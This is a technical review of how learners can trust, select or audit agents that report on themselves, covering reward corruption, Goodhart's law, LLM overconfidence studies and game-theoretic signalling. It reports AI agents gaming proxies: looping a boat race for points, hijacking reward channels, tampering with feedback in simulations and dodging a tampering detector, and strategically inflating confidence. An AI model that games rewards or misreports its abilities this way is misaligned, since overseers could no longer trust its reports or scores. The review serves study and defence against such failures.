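# Learning from agents' reports about themselves: reward corruption and proxy optimisation in multi-agent systems

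## Self-reports, verified outcomes and how a proxy fails

Learning from self-reports means deciding which agents to trust, select or imitate from what they report about themselves. An agent here is any system that carries out tasks and sends signals about them, such as a language model that repairs software. The learner is the system that uses those signals to update its beliefs or behaviour. It may be a router that assigns each job to one of several models, a platform that ranks agents, a coordinator that divides up a project, or another agent that copies whichever neighbour seems to do best.

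Such reports commonly cover an agent's reward, its confidence or ability, and its standing, which is the trust or rank it holds in a system. An agent may report the reward it has received so that others can imitate what earned it. It may state its confidence or ability as, for instance, an 80% chance of finishing a task correctly. Each of these signals is a self-report when the agent itself produces it. Other members of the system can also confer standing, for example, but an agent that introduces itself as the top-rated specialist is reporting its own.

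A verified outcome is the result of a check whose verdict the reporting agent does not control, such as hidden tests run on submitted code. A track record is a history of an agent's outcomes, recorded by someone other than the agent. An audit checks the true outcome of only some reports, chosen without regard to their content.

Self-reports take almost no effort to produce and can arrive before the work does. When what a sender gains depends on its report, the report becomes a proxy, a measurable signal that the learner uses in place of the quantity that matters. The sender can then engage in proxy optimisation, improving the report while the work stays the same or gets worse.

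### Reward and regret

Much of the research on this problem uses the terms of reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and feedback. At each step the system observes the state of its environment, chooses an action according to a policy (a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state) and receives a numerical reward. Training adjusts the policy to increase the expected total reward. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) weight the reward at step t by γ^t in this total, where 0 ≤ γ < 1, so that later rewards count for less. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn this way in a shared environment.

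*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes the true reward, which the designers intended, from the observed reward, which the agent receives. A systematic difference between the two is called reward corruption. The paper cites an agent that Amodei and Clark trained on a boat-racing game. The agent found that it could circle in a small lagoon and hit the same targets repeatedly, which earned it a high score even though it lost every race.

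Regret is how much less true reward a learner earns than the best policy available to someone who knew the environment from the start. Because regret counts only true reward, it can grow while the learner's observed reward rises.

### Two agents and one learner

Suppose agent A succeeds on 80% of tasks and reports 80%, while agent B succeeds on 50% and reports 95%. A learner that chooses the agent with the higher reported success rate sends every task to B. It loses an average of 0.3 successes per task compared with sending them to A, so its regret after T tasks is 0.3T. The loss continues because the learner never compares the reports with actual results.

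Another learner gives n tasks to each agent, checks the results and prefers the agent with the higher success rate. It ranks the two wrongly only if the observed gap falls short of the true gap by 0.3 or more. Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the chance that a sum of independent bounded quantities strays far from its expected value, applies directly. The observed gap is a sum of 2n independent results, each of which can move it by at most 1/n, so the chance of a wrong ranking is at most

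exp(−2 × 0.3² / (2n × 1/n²)) = exp(−0.09n).

With 51 checked tasks each, the bound is still slightly above 1%; with 52 it is 0.93%. The bound is loose because it doesn't use the exact success rates, and a normal approximation puts the chance of error at 52 tasks below 0.1%. The general bound for a gap d is exp(−nd²), so agents that differ by only 0.1 would need 461 tasks each for the same guarantee.

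Testing also loses fewer successes than following claims. The second learner gives half of the 104 test tasks to B and forgoes about 16 successes. The learner that follows claims forgoes about 31 over the same number of tasks and continues to lose successes afterwards.

### Four causes of a false signal

B's report of 95% could be false for several reasons, and what a learner can do about it depends on the reason.

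Noise is random error with no bias in either direction. If B's reports scattered evenly around 50%, a learner could get close to the truth by averaging enough of them. Everitt and colleagues point out that most reinforcement learning methods already allow for a noisy reward. Corruption is harder to handle because the observed reward may be a biased estimate of the true one. The boat's score is high on every circuit of the lagoon, so more circuits would only make a learner more confident in the wrong estimate.

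Miscalibration is a difference between stated confidence and actual success rate, whatever produced it. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, measured it on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of substantial software repairs. They had three models, all since superseded, write patches, and then had a second agent built on the same model estimate the chance that a patch worked. The estimates for GPT-5.2-Codex averaged 73%, and 35% of its patches worked. For Gemini 3 Pro the figures were 77% and 22%, for Claude Opus 4.5 61% and 27%. A learner that chose among the three by these claims would have taken Gemini and passed over GPT, whose real success rate was 13 points higher. (On 100 tasks the difference between 22% and 27% is too small to rank the other two.)

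A learner with access to outcomes can correct a consistent overstatement. When Kaddour and colleagues fitted a curve from GPT's stated confidence to its actual results, the average calibration error fell from 0.42 to 0.01. But the correction could not add information that the estimates lacked. GPT's estimates scored 0.58 at separating working patches from broken ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) covers simpler work, 1,140 short Python tasks, and the models gave their estimates before trying them. Every Llama, GPT and Claude model in the comparison overestimated its success rate. Overconfidence seemed to shrink among the more capable Claude models, but the other two families showed no such trend. Neither procedure rewarded a model for a high estimate, so these results are not evidence of deceit.

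In strategic misreporting, an agent reports something other than what it believes because it benefits from the difference. *The Confidence Game* (2026) models a user who decides whether to delegate to an agent after it signals high or low confidence. Some agents are honest and others act in their own interest. Truthful reporting by the strategic agents cannot be an equilibrium in the first period. They can signal more confidence than they have, but the model also gives them a reason to signal less. If every strategic agent always signalled high, a low signal would convince the user that its sender was honest and would secure the next delegation. A learner that marks down every confident claim may therefore reward agents for understating their confidence.

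Tampering acts on the channel that carries the signal. Everitt and colleagues imagine a household robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and gives the maximum reading, and a more capable agent that hijacks its reward channel on purpose. In both cases, the reward the learner receives no longer depends on the work. Tampering can even make an agent's honest report false before it reaches the learner. If the agent can overwrite a test's result, the test no longer verifies the outcome. The formal model of reward corruption, discussed in a later section, covers all these cases by letting the observed reward depend on both the true reward and the state the agent is in.

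A single overconfident report is not enough to tell whether the cause is noise, miscalibration or strategic misreporting. Repeated observation helps somewhat, because noise varies from one report to the next, miscalibration persists even when the agent has nothing at stake, and strategic misreporting should change when the payoff changes.

### Inflation without intent

Even when every agent is honest, a learner that picks the agent with the highest self-reported success rate tends to pick one that has overestimated itself. Suppose 100 agents each succeed on 60% of tasks and estimate their own success rates with independent, normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of ten percentage points. The highest of the 100 reports will average about 85%, but the agent that made it will still succeed on only 60% of tasks.

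Repetition makes this worse if the winners' habits spread. *The natural selection of bad science* (Smaldino and McElreath, 2016) simulates this effect in competing research laboratories. Each laboratory tests hypotheses and publishes what it can. More effort per study lowers the rate of false positives but also the number of studies. Laboratories with many publications are more likely to pass their methods on to new laboratories, while old ones disappear. Effort declines and the share of published findings that are false rises, even though the modelled researchers never cheat or reason about incentives. The process requires only that methods vary, affect success and are to some extent inherited.

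*Replication of the natural selection of bad science* (Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues, 2023) tested the simulation with newly written code; the original authors joined only later, to discuss the results. The new code reproduced the findings, except that a programming error in the original had hidden a brief phase in which laboratories mostly repeated earlier studies, because repeats were easier to publish. Effort fell during that phase because selection favoured low-effort repeats. Once it had fallen far enough, low-effort new studies brought greater rewards and repeats declined. The original conclusion stood, which makes the model's logic fairly secure, though it remains a simulation. For real laboratories, Smaldino and McElreath have indirect evidence, which they describe as persuasive but not conclusive. Across 44 reviews of studies in the social and behavioural sciences from 1960 to 2011,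 the average chance of detecting a small true effect was 24%, and it did not improve over time despite decades of advice.

*Open science and modified funding lotteries* (2019) states the requirement more generally as a bottleneck in hiring or promotion and an exploitable metric that helps people get through it. A platform that keeps the agents with the best self-reports and copies their prompts or settings fits the same description. Overstatement would spread on such a platform even if none of its agents could represent the idea of deceiving anyone.

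### Goodhart's law

The general principle is named after Charles Goodhart, a British economist who wrote in a 1975 paper on monetary policy that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control ...". The more familiar wording is that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines a Goodhart effect as what happens when optimisation causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse, and distinguishes four mechanisms.

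In *regressional* failure, the proxy equals the goal plus an error, so selecting for a high proxy value favours both a high goal value and a high error. The 100 honest agents are an extreme case because they differ only in error. When agents also differ in ability, those with higher claims are still better on average, but by less than their claims suggest.

In an *extremal* failure, the proxy tracks the true reward in the range where someone measured the relationship, but not outside that range. A proxy can correlate with the true reward across everything a reference policy does, yet differ from it without limit in situations that policy never enters. Under the definition Liu and colleagues use, reward hacking occurs when optimising such a proxy gives less true reward than the reference policy did. *Embedded Agency* (2019) notes that the failure may be invisible under weak optimisation and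 appear only when the optimisation becomes strong, so a trial may not reveal it.

In causal failures, the proxy and the goal may be correlated because something else drives both. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives answer length as an example. If informative answers tend to be both longer and better, length predicts quality, but selecting for length produces longer answers that are no better. Confidence may work similarly. An agent that has tested its code has grounds for confidence and a better chance of success, but training it to sound confident does not make it test its code or improve its chance of success.

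In the adversarial case, other agents know the metric and adjust their behaviour in response. *Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) analyses people who differ both in how they would act if nobody were judging them and in how easily they can increase the action that others judge. As the stakes rise, the action reveals more about gaming ability and less about natural behaviour.

A much simpler calculation than theirs shows the direction of the effect. Let each report equal the agent's quality plus s times its skill at inflating reports, where quality and skill are independent and have equal variance, and s stands for the stakes. The correlation between report and quality is then 1/√(1 + s²). When nothing depends on the report, the correlation is 1, so a designer who measured it before attaching a reward would find a perfect proxy. It falls to 0.71 at s = 1 and 0.32 at s = 3, even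 though the agents' quality has not changed.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the distribution of the gap between goal and measure determines whether over-optimising the measure is useless for the goal (the weak form of Goodhart's law) or harmful to it (the strong form). Gaps with long tails, where very large errors are not vanishingly rare, make the law more likely to hold, roughly because the most extreme scores then tend to come from extreme errors. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) extends the analysis and includes a favourable case, in which the proxy stays informative under any amount of selection pressure and the goal rises to its maximum. Stated probabilities have a further problem, because they cannot go above 100%. When Kaddour and colleagues asked for estimates before any work began, Gemini's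 averaged 99%, which left almost no room to tell an easy task from a hard one.

Track records can lose their value too, even when other people compile them. The h-index, proposed in 2005, is the largest number h such that a scientist has h papers with at least h citations each, and databases compute it from other people's citations. Koltun and Hafner (2021), in *The h-index is no longer an effective correlate of scientific reputation*, compared scientists' ranking by h-index with their ranking by scientific awards. Among highly cited physicists, the rank correlation stayed between 0.33 and 0.36 from 1990 to 2010 but had dropped to 0.00 by 2019. Over those years, papers with hundreds or thousands of authors became common. The decline persisted when Koltun and Hafner left out scientists who averaged more than 100 coauthors, but a version of the index that divides citations among coauthors stayed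 correlated with awards. These results don't prove that rewarding the h-index caused its decline, since authorship may have changed for other reasons.

### What verified outcomes cost

Using verified outcomes prevents the simplest failure, in which an agent gains by changing only a reported number. Agents may still learn to game the check itself, which a later section discusses, and verified outcomes also have other drawbacks.

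A claim can guide the choice of agent before work starts, but a verified outcome is available only afterwards, when the agent may have changed. Checks also take labour or computing time, and often nobody pays for them. Smaldino and McElreath cite an estimate that less than 1% of psychological research is ever replicated. In the two-agent example, suppose that one check costs as much as one success is worth. The learner would then need about 400 tasks to recover the cost of the 104 checks. A learner with only 50 tasks to assign would do better with a few checks and a less certain ranking.

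The least visible problem is missing data, because a learner ordinarily sees results only for the agents it chooses. Add to the example an agent C that succeeds on 90% of tasks but reports 45%. A learner that tries agents in order of their reported success rates, highest first, will find that B succeeds on only 50% of tasks, switch to A, find that A achieves the 80% it reported, and stay with A. The learner then loses an average of 0.1 successes per task, and no result ever contradicts C's report because C never gets a task. To find the mistake, the learner would have to give C tasks even though C reports a lower success rate than A.

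## Proofs about sources that report only on themselves

A learner that hears about each agent only from that agent may never find out which reports are false, however many it receives. The closest formal results concern the states of an environment. Everitt and colleagues modelled a learner that moves between states and, in each one, observes only that state's reward, which may be false. They proved how much such a learner can lose and what further information would let it find the true rewards. Applying these results to agents requires extra assumptions.

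### Corrupt reward decision processes

A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical description of a reinforcement learning problem. It has a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function that gives the probability of reaching each state after each action, and a reward. To these, Everitt and colleagues add a corruption function C. In their corrupt reward Markov decision process, every state s has a true reward R(s) between 0 and 1, but the learner observes

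R̂(s) = C_s(R(s)),

where C_s is the corruption in state s. If C_s leaves every value unchanged, the state is not corrupt. For the household robot with the faulty sensor, C_s turns any true reward into 1 in the shower and changes nothing elsewhere.

The learner knows only that its process belongs to a certain class, and its regret depends on which process it is in. Worst-case regret is the largest regret over all processes in the class. This is a severe standard, because a single unfavourable process can determine it, however improbable that process is.

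### Reversing every reward

The no-free-lunch theorem applies when nothing limits the corruption. If the class contains every possible reward function and every possible corruption function, any policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy.

The proof pairs each process with its mirror image. Take a process with true reward R and corruption C. In the mirror image, the true reward is R⁻(s) = 1 − R(s), so the best state becomes the worst, and the corruption is C⁻_s(x) = C_s(1 − x). The observed reward in the mirror image is then

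C⁻_s(R⁻(s)) = C_s(1 − (1 − R(s))) = C_s(R(s)),

exactly as in the original. The learner sees the same things in both processes and therefore behaves the same way in both.

Suppose a policy collects a total true reward of G over t steps in the original. Because the two true rewards add up to 1 in every state, it collects t − G in the mirror image. Let G_max and G_min be the highest and lowest totals that any policy can collect in the original. The policy's regret in the original is G_max − G. The best possible total in the mirror image is t − G_min, so the regret there is G − G_min. The two regrets add up to G_max − G_min, so at least one of them is at least half of that. Choosing the process in which G_max − G_min is largest completes the proof.

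Suppose the robot observes a reward of 1 in the shower and 0 in the kitchen. Either both readings are right, or both are wrong and it should be in the kitchen. If it spends a fraction f of its time in the shower, it loses 1 − f per step if the readings are right and f if they are wrong. Tossing a coin at every step guarantees an expected loss of one half per step, and no amount of experience allows a better guarantee.

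Everitt and colleagues do not find the result surprising, since unlimited corruption leaves no connection between observed and true reward. It means that any method for learning from possibly false rewards must assume something about how they can be false. Everitt and colleagues reject one natural assumption, that every observed reward lies within ε of the true one, under which a learner that chose the highest observed reward would lose at most 2ε per step. Their own examples violate it: the boat in the lagoon and the robot in the shower both receive a high observed reward when the true reward is near zero.

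### A few corrupt states are enough

They assume instead that corruption is rare. Some states may be safe, meaning that the designers have made sure their rewards are correct, and at most q of the remaining risky states are corrupt. They also assume an easy environment, where the learner can get from any state to any other and stay in any state, and where good states are common. For instance, at least half the risky states must have a true reward of one half or more.

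Even so, some learners do almost as badly as possible. Everitt and colleagues construct a class with n risky states, at most two of them corrupt, in which these learners' average regret per step approaches 1 − 1/n. Suppose there are 100 risky states with observed rewards of 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1.00. An ordinary reinforcement learner visits them all and settles in the state with an observed reward of 1.00. The class also includes a process in which the highest and lowest readings are swapped, so that state is really worth 0.01 and the state that reads 0.01 is worth 1.00. In that process the learner loses 0.99 at every step, although 98 of the 100 readings are accurate.

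Knowing that rewards can be corrupt doesn't by itself reduce worst-case regret. Everitt and colleagues also analyse a Bayesian agent, which assigns a probability to every process in the class, updates those probabilities as it observes rewards, and maximises expected true reward. This agent may distrust a reading of 1.00, but once it has seen every state, it will normally expect some state to have the highest true reward, perhaps the one that shows 0.97. The class contains a process with the same observations in which that state has a true reward of 0.01 and the state showing 0.01 has a true reward of 1.00. The Bayesian agent's worst-case regret is therefore the same 1 − 1/n.

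This result concerns the worst process in the class. A Bayesian agent could still do well on average if its prior happened to be good, but its success would come from the prior rather than from experience. When two processes produce the same observations, those observations never change the relative odds the agent assigned to them at the start.

### Observing a state from elsewhere

Everitt and colleagues attribute the failure to each state being "self-observing", meaning that the learner gets information about a state's reward only while in that state. If a corrupt state shows a much higher reward than its true one, no observation ever contradicts it. They call such a state "self-aggrandising".

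Their remedy is decoupled feedback, which lets the learner observe the reward of one state while in another. In state s, it sees a pair consisting of some state s′ and a reading of the reward of s′. Corruption depends on where the learner is when it takes the reading. A faulty sensor in the shower may corrupt everything the robot observes there, but the robot can go to the kitchen and ask someone there whether standing in the shower is worthwhile.

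The paper's smallest example has two states, s₁ and s₂. Each has a true reward of 0 or 1, and at most one is corrupt. The learner observes a reward of 0 for s₁ and 1 for s₂.

| What the learner can observe | Readings taken in s₁ | Readings taken in s₂ | True rewards of (s₁, s₂) that remain possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the state it is in | s₁ = 0 | s₂ = 1 | (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) |
| Both states from either one | s₁ = 0, s₂ = 1 | s₁ = 0, s₂ = 1 | (0, 1) |

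Without decoupling, the learner can rule out only (1, 0), which would require both readings to be false. Either reading alone could still be false. With decoupling, any pair other than (0, 1) would require both states to be corrupt, which the assumption rules out.

Under the general theorem, a learner can discover every true reward in a finite expected time if it can observe each state either from a safe state or from more than 2q states. In the second case, the learner can trust the majority reading, because at most q readings are false, at least q + 1 are true, and true readings of the same reward all agree. The two-state example does not meet this condition, since two observers are not more than 2q when q is 1. The learner can find the true reward there only because the two readings agree, and it would have needed a third if they had conflicted.

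With self-observation, exactly one state provides readings of each reward. If no state is safe, the condition 1 > 2q holds only when q = 0, meaning there is no corruption.

Everitt and colleagues also show that, when the conditions hold, the Bayesian agent's average regret falls to zero over time, so the agent that failed before succeeds with the additional observations. The proof gives only a rough indication of how quickly this happens. It bounds the expected learning time at 4D|A|^(2D)|S|³ steps, where D is the largest expected number of steps between any two states by the quickest route. For ten states, two actions and D = 3, that is 768,000 steps, though a learner that explored more selectively than the random walk in the proof should need far fewer.

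Some kinds of real feedback satisfy the conditions more easily than others. A supervisor who evaluates any situation once the robot is back in the laboratory provides a safe observer for every state. Inferring rewards from a person's behaviour is less reliable, because actions mostly carry information about nearby states. Everitt and colleagues describe a learner that misreads the person's action in one of two states, so the person always seems to want to stay there. Nothing the person does in the other state can correct the mistake, and the learner stays in the wrong state.

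### Decoupled feedback in trained agents

Later work turned decoupling into a method for neural networks. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) extended the formal model by separating training from evaluation, which normally use the same reward. The learner is trained on feedback, which it can influence, and evaluated by the true reward, which it cannot change. The model also lets the learner ask about an action it has not taken.

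Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, describe a way to remove the benefit of tampering with scores. At each step, their learner draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one and asks a supervisor to score the other, and only the scored action becomes more or less likely in future. Suppose that pressing a certain button adds ten points to whatever score comes next. An ordinary learner credits those points to the button press. In the decoupled version, the points go to whichever action the learner asked about, and over many steps they favour no action over another. Uesato and colleagues prove that the expected change to the policy is then the same as it would be without tampering. The proof requires that tampering add the same amount to every score, so it does not cover an agent that can raise the scores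 of particular actions.

They tested this in a simulated room where an agent collects apples. The room stores the feedback as the distance between two blocks, which the agent can push. A standard reinforcement learner moved the blocks in 78% of episodes and earned an average true reward of 1.0. One decoupled learner tampered in 6% of episodes and earned 13.7, and another tampered in 12% and earned 11.9. For comparison, an agent trained on secure rewards disturbed the blocks in 6% of episodes and earned 14.8.

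Decoupling explains only part of that improvement. Learners that received approval scores for the actions they took, and optimised only the next score, tampered in 18% and 26% of episodes. Decoupling lowered these rates by a further 12 to 14 percentage points. The results are averages over two training runs. The supervisor was a network that had already learned the task from the true rewards, so the experiments did not test an ignorant or dishonest supervisor. When a separately trained detector penalised tampering, the agent learned to move each block a little at a time and still tampered in 84% of episodes.

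### Choosing at random among good options

When extra observations are unavailable, a learner can reduce its exposure to corrupt rewards by optimising less. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed quantilisation for this purpose, and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes it as an error-tolerant framework for software agents. In the version that Everitt and colleagues analyse, the learner visits every state, picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ, and stays there.

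The bound on its regret follows from counting. If good states are as common as the easy environment requires, at least (1 − δ)|S| states pass the threshold. At worst, q of them are corrupt and worth nothing, while the others are worth at least δ. The expected true reward per step is therefore at least

δ(1 − q / ((1 − δ)|S|)).

This is highest when δ = 1 − √(q/|S|), which limits average regret to 1 − (1 − √(q/|S|))². The limit is about 0.06 if 0.1% of states are corrupt, 0.19 if 1% are, and 0.53 if 10% are. In the process with 100 states and two swapped readings, the threshold would be about 0.86. The learner would choose among fifteen states, one of them corrupt, and lose about 0.14 per step on average instead of 0.99.

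Randomness helps because the corrupt states in these examples are the ones a maximiser prefers. If corruption affected states at random, choosing randomly would have no advantage. The method of randomising also matters. Many learning algorithms occasionally take a random action, but if most actions lead to the corrupt state, most random actions will too.

Everitt and colleagues simulated a grid of 25 tiles. One tile showed a reward of 1 but was worth nothing, and one, two or four goal tiles were worth 0.9 each. Over 100 runs of a million steps, Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, averaged an observed reward of about 0.92 and a true reward of 0.03 or less. With four goal tiles, quantilisers averaged a true reward between 0.67 and 0.77, depending on the threshold. With one goal tile, they averaged 0.38 at a threshold of 0.2, 0.13 at 0.5 and 0.05 at 0.8.

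The single-goal figures are puzzling because empty tiles were worth 0.1, so every threshold should have admitted the same two tiles, the goal and the corrupt one. A fair draw between them would earn about 0.45. Everitt and colleagues say only that the best threshold varied with the number of goals. The four-goal results support the theory better, since they are close to the 0.72 that a fair draw would give. Individual runs still differed greatly, because one draw decides where the learner spends nearly all its time.

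### From states to agents

Applying Everitt and colleagues' results to agents that describe themselves is an interpretation, since they prove nothing about such agents directly. In this interpretation, relying on an agent corresponds to visiting a state, the agent's real quality to the true reward, and its self-report to the observed reward. A platform that receives only self-reports then has one observer per agent. Unless it can be sure that all the reports are honest, it meets neither of the two conditions for learning the truth. If agent A claims 80% and agent B claims 95%, either could be better, and repeating the same claims a thousand times would not show which.

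The comparison no longer holds once the platform can check work. In the formal model, even visiting a state yields only its possibly corrupt reading. A platform that gives A a task and runs hidden tests on the result learns something that A did not report. The tests are a safe observer, and one safe observer per agent is enough however many agents lie. If the platform relies instead on agents' reports about one another, it needs more than 2q reports about each agent, where q is the number of potential liars, so three potential liars require at least seven reports.

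The bound q is also a poor fit for agents. Under the theorem, a state is corrupt if it gives even one false reading. If every agent exaggerates its own ability but describes all the others accurately, then every agent counts as corrupt and the guarantee disappears, even though the platform could learn the truth by discarding what each agent reports about itself.

Agents can also change their behaviour, but the states in these proofs cannot, because the corruption function is fixed. Everitt and colleagues list corruption that varies over time, or responds to the learner's actions, as an open question. The theorem therefore does not cover an agent that reports accurately until the platform trusts it and then begins to exaggerate, and a record of its early accuracy would make the problem worse.

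The majority argument holds however the q false observers collude, because the accurate ones still outnumber them. It fails if the number of false observers grows too large, either because agents recruit others or because one agent registers under several names, as discussed in the section on ratings. Quantilisation has the same weakness, since its guarantee depends on the proportion of false reports among the attractive ones.

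Honest observers may all make the same mistake, a possibility the theorem excludes by assuming that observers outside the corrupt group see the exact truth. If seven honest reviewers were each right 80% of the time and made independent errors, their majority would be right about 97% of the time. If they all made the same errors, it would be right only 80% of the time, however many reviewers there were. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses such a case in reinforcement learning from human feedback, where a model learns its reward from people's preferences between responses. If raters tend to prefer responses that affirm a stated view, even without coordination or intent, the learned reward also favours agreement. The analysis leaves sampling error aside, so collecting more ratings from the same population would not remove the bias.

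### When most evaluators are wrong

Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Objective Decoupling in Social Reinforcement Learning*, study a learner whose evaluators are mostly wrong. Each evaluator reports the true reward plus a personal bias and random noise. Biased evaluators may be sycophantic, approving of what the learner already favours, or they may penalise good work. If the action with the highest average report has a true reward Δ below that of the best action, a learner that optimises the reports well loses about Δ at nearly every step, so its true regret over T steps is at least TΔ minus a term that grows only slightly faster than √T. Learning from the reports more efficiently doesn't help, because the learner reaches the wrong action sooner.

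The method weights evaluators by how well their reports match independent checks, not by how many of them agree. At random steps, about 10% of the total in the main experiments, the learner makes a check z that doesn't depend on any evaluator. It then multiplies each evaluator's weight by exp(−η|y − z|), where y is that evaluator's report and η sets the speed of adjustment. It rescales the weights to add up to 1 and uses the weighted average of the reports as its reward. If biased evaluators disagree with the checks by an average of γ more than honest ones do, their share of the weight falls exponentially. Suppose there are eight biased evaluators and two honest ones, with η = 0.5 and γ = 1. The biased group starts with four times the honest group's weight, and after ten checks it has about 3% of the honest group's weight.

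Ghasemi and Crowley tested this in three simulations where 80% of evaluators were biased:

- In a grid world, the majority praised a worthless tile and played down the danger of lava. Learners that used the mean or the median report settled on the worthless tile, while the weighted learner avoided the lava and reached the goal.
- In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the majority penalised movement. The standard learner stood still. The weighted one hopped about as well as a learner that had trained on the true reward.
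- In a choice among ten actions, the comparison included Dawid–Skene, a method that estimates each evaluator's reliability from its agreement with the others. Its regret grew in proportion to time, like that of simple averaging, whereas the weighted learner's regret levelled off.

Ghasemi and Crowley then varied the proportion of biased evaluators in the third simulation. Dawid–Skene did best at 20%, began to deteriorate at 40% and had collapsed at 60%, when accurate evaluators were no longer a majority. The weighted learner coped with all three proportions. Every method failed at 100%. Ghasemi and Crowley describe this as failing safely because, they say, all the weights fall to zero, but the rescaling step makes that impossible, so the learner must still follow some evaluator.

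These results depend mostly on the checks. The theory assumes that a check is an unbiased reading of the true reward. In the list of settings for Hopper, the check is the true reward itself, though another passage describes it as a test of whether effort produces forward movement. The experiment is therefore good evidence that occasional access to the true reward can identify honest sources, but weaker evidence that a simple hand-written rule could do the same. Ghasemi and Crowley name their reliance on fixed, hand-designed checks as the main limitation.

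They also consider evaluators that adapt to keep their influence. If honest reports differ from the checks by σ on average, a biased evaluator can match that record only if its bias is at most 2σ. Simulated evaluators that adjusted their bias to regain weight reduced it almost to zero. But the guarantee weakens as the checks become less precise, and it applies only to average bias. In the grid world, the learner discovered the liars because they lied about lava. An evaluator that told the truth about lava and lied only about the worthless tile would have gone undetected.

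In *Learning When to Trust in Contextual Social Bandits*, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026) study evaluators of this kind, who are truthful in some contexts and biased in others. They argue that without audits, no method of combining reports can succeed if liars may be the majority in the contexts that matter. Their argument resembles the mirror-image proof in using two situations that produce the same reports but call for opposite actions.

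The proof as printed has a gap. In one of its two situations, the true rewards match what the liars report, so all the evaluators agree, while in the other a minority dissents, so a learner could tell the situations apart. The conclusion holds if the two groups exchange roles between the two situations. Suppose two evaluators prefer one action and eight prefer the other. The reports are then identical whether the two or the eight are honest. This version assumes that the learner does not know which group is honest, because a learner that knew the minority was right could follow it.

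Ghasemi and Crowley's learner uses audits to estimate the contexts in which each evaluator is reliable. They simulated two honest evaluators, three that reversed the rewards in half of all contexts, and five that gave every action a score of about 1. A learner that used the median report did worse than one that used the mean. They attribute the median's failure to the biased majority, which can make the middle report as misleading as the rest. The regret of the learner that estimated reliability by context levelled off near 100. This learner failed to learn which evaluators to trust when fewer than about 1% of rounds were audited, and auditing more than about 5% of rounds added little.

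Trusting a biased evaluator leaves a permanent error in the learner's estimates, while ignoring an honest one only slows learning, so Ghasemi and Crowley recommend a cautious threshold for trust. They also propose a comparison with a learner that uses only the audits, but they don't mention how it performed when they discuss the results, so it is unclear how much the evaluators' reports added. The simulated evaluators never changed their strategies, and the analysis excludes evaluators that could corrupt the audits.

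## Proofs about choosing among agents that can misreport

The proofs in the previous section treat false reports as a fixed part of the environment. But an agent that wants work will choose its report based on how the learner is likely to respond. Game theorists analyse such situations by looking for a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no participant can gain by changing only its own.

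### Free claims and costly ones

Suppose good agents succeed on 90% of tasks and poor ones on 40%, both kinds are equally common, and every agent wants the work. If agents can make any claim without penalty, all of them claim to be good, and the learner still expects a success rate of 65% after hearing the claims. Interpreting the claims differently would not help, because poor agents would also send any message that raised the sender's chance of getting the task. A learner choosing between two such agents can therefore do no better than pick at random. If it knew which agents were good, it would succeed 77.5% of the time, because at least one of the two is good in three cases out of four.

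Economists call costless, unverifiable messages cheap talk. In *Lecture 4*, an MIT lecture on the subject, Wolitzky (2024) explains that cheap talk always has a "babbling" equilibrium, in which the messages carry no information. When the sender always prefers the same one of two decisions, every equilibrium is a babbling equilibrium.

In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) analysed senders and receivers whose interests differ only partly. Suppose an agent knows its own ability θ, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The learner wants to give it tasks of difficulty θ, but the agent would prefer θ + b, perhaps because harder tasks pay more. Each side's loss is the squared distance from the difficulty it prefers. The learner can't trust exact reports, because every agent would slightly overstate its ability. In equilibrium, the agent reveals only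 which of several intervals contains its ability. Each interval is 4b longer than the one below it, so N intervals fit only if 2N(N − 1)b < 1.

With b = 0.01, there can be up to seven intervals. With b = 0.1, there can be only two, which meet at 0.3, and the learner assigns a difficulty of 0.15 to agents in the lower one and 0.65 to agents in the upper one. An agent with an ability of 0.2 would like a difficulty of 0.3, but it cannot ask for slightly more than 0.15. Its only alternative is 0.65, which is even further from what it wants. Once b reaches 0.25, reports carry no information at all. (In their *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, Kono and Kandori (2021) corrected errors in the original existence proof, but the theorem itself was right.)

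An agent that always wants work may still be able to say credibly which work suits it best. In one of Wolitzky's examples, a seller offers two goods whose values to the buyer are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, as is the value of buying nothing. Without communication, the buyer buys half the time. If the seller says which good is better, the buyer buys two thirds of the time, and the seller gains nothing by lying. Similarly, an agent might tell a router whether it is better at debugging or at writing documentation. Wolitzky questions how robust such equilibria are, because the sender does equally well whichever message it sends. An agent that slightly preferred debugging would claim to be better at it.

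An agent's claim to be good is informative when a poor agent expects to lose more by making it than the task is worth, and a good agent expects to lose less. Suppose a task is worth 3 units to any agent that gets it, and an agent that claims to be good must leave a deposit d, which it forfeits if it fails. A good agent that fails 10% of the time expects to lose 0.1d, and a poor agent that fails 60% of the time expects to lose 0.6d. Any deposit between 5 and 30 separates the two, provided the learner can verify failure. A flat fee would not separate them, because both kinds of agent would pay the same amount for the same gain. The next section covers payments that encourage agents to state accurate probabilities.

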